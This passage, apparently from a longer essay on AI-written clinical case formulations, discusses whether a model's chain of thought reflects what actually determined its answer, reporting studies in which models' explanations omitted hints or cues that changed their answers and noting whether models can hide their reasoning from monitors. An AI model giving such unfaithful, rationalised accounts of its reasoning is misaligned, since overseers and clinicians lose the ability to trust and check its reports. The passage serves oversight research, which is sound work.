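The expert scored highest for consistency but lowest on the list. The differences on the list are small, and the expert's lead in consistency was statistically significant over only two of the four versions. The expert also wrote much shorter texts, which may have revealed the author to the rater. Still, the expert had left material out on purpose so that the client could take in the rest, and the list could record only that it was missing.

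### Whether the stated steps produced the answer

An AI system can also explain how it reached a formulation. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Researchers usually test this by changing something that should be irrelevant and checking whether the chain of thought mentions its influence.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user or worked examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

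Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. They put hints in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are out of date, so these percentages should not be applied to current systems, but the method still works. An overseer could request Irene's formulation twice, once with a referral letter that suggests a childhood cause and once without it. If only the version written with the letter identifies her father as a cause, and the letter is missing from its stated reasons, those reasons are incomplete.

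Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models depend on their written reasoning steps by cutting the steps short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not depended on them. The results varied greatly between tasks. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) offer some reassurance. They found that models had difficulty hiding their reasoning when a task was too hard to do without writing it out. Formulation may not be such a task, since ChatGPT-3.5, which does not reason before answering, wrote the formulations in Abbas and colleagues' study in under ten seconds.

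Building a formulation in stages avoids part of the problem. In Gupta and colleagues' system, a program draws the arrows directly from the model's answers to the true-or-false questions, but why the model answered "true" remains unknown. Ong and colleagues' system attaches a short explanation to each link, picked at random from those given by the models that voted for the link most strongly. The other models may have voted for different reasons.

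### Clinicians' accounts of their own judgements

People also give reasons that did not determine their choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left, but no one mentioned position as a reason.

To study expert judgement, researchers compare the weights people say they give to different facts with the weights that best predict their decisions. A therapist might rate a hundred short cases for a core belief and say they weighed childhood, work and sleep about equally, when childhood alone predicts nearly all the ratings. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's 1971 review of such studies found that judges tend to overestimate how much they use minor facts and underestimate how much they rely on a few major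 ones. Later experiments by Reilly and Doherty gave a more favourable picture of people's self-knowledge, because many could recognise their own pattern of weights among other people's.

These studies concern ratings and choices, not full case formulations, and their measures are not comparable with the percentages for AI models. But they do show that a therapist's explanation may be a rationalisation, so it is unreasonable to reject an AI system's explanation merely because it may be one too.

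### Checking the steps on their merits

One response is that a checker can assess the steps of a formulation, like those of a proof, regardless of how the writer reached them. On this view, an overseer should spend their time on the evidence and ignore whether the stated reasoning is faithful.

That works for claims the evidence can settle, such as claim 3. For claim 4, it matters how the system found its evidence. Suppose the system chooses a belief first and then searches the interview for support. If the interview contains 60 remarks, and each has an independent 10% chance of seeming to fit a false belief, the system has about a 95% chance of finding at least three that fit. Three supporting quotations would be almost as easy to produce for a false belief as for a true one. A checker who sees only the quotations, and assumes they led the system to the belief, will give them far too much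 weight.

Faithfulness also matters if the overseer wants to rely on the system again. If the system blames a critical father whenever the notes mention one, a sound argument about Irene shows little about how it will handle the next patient. The overseer could test for this by changing the notes so that her father was patient about poor marks, while leaving everything at work the same. If the system still traces her belief to him, the dinners described in the original formulation were not its reason.
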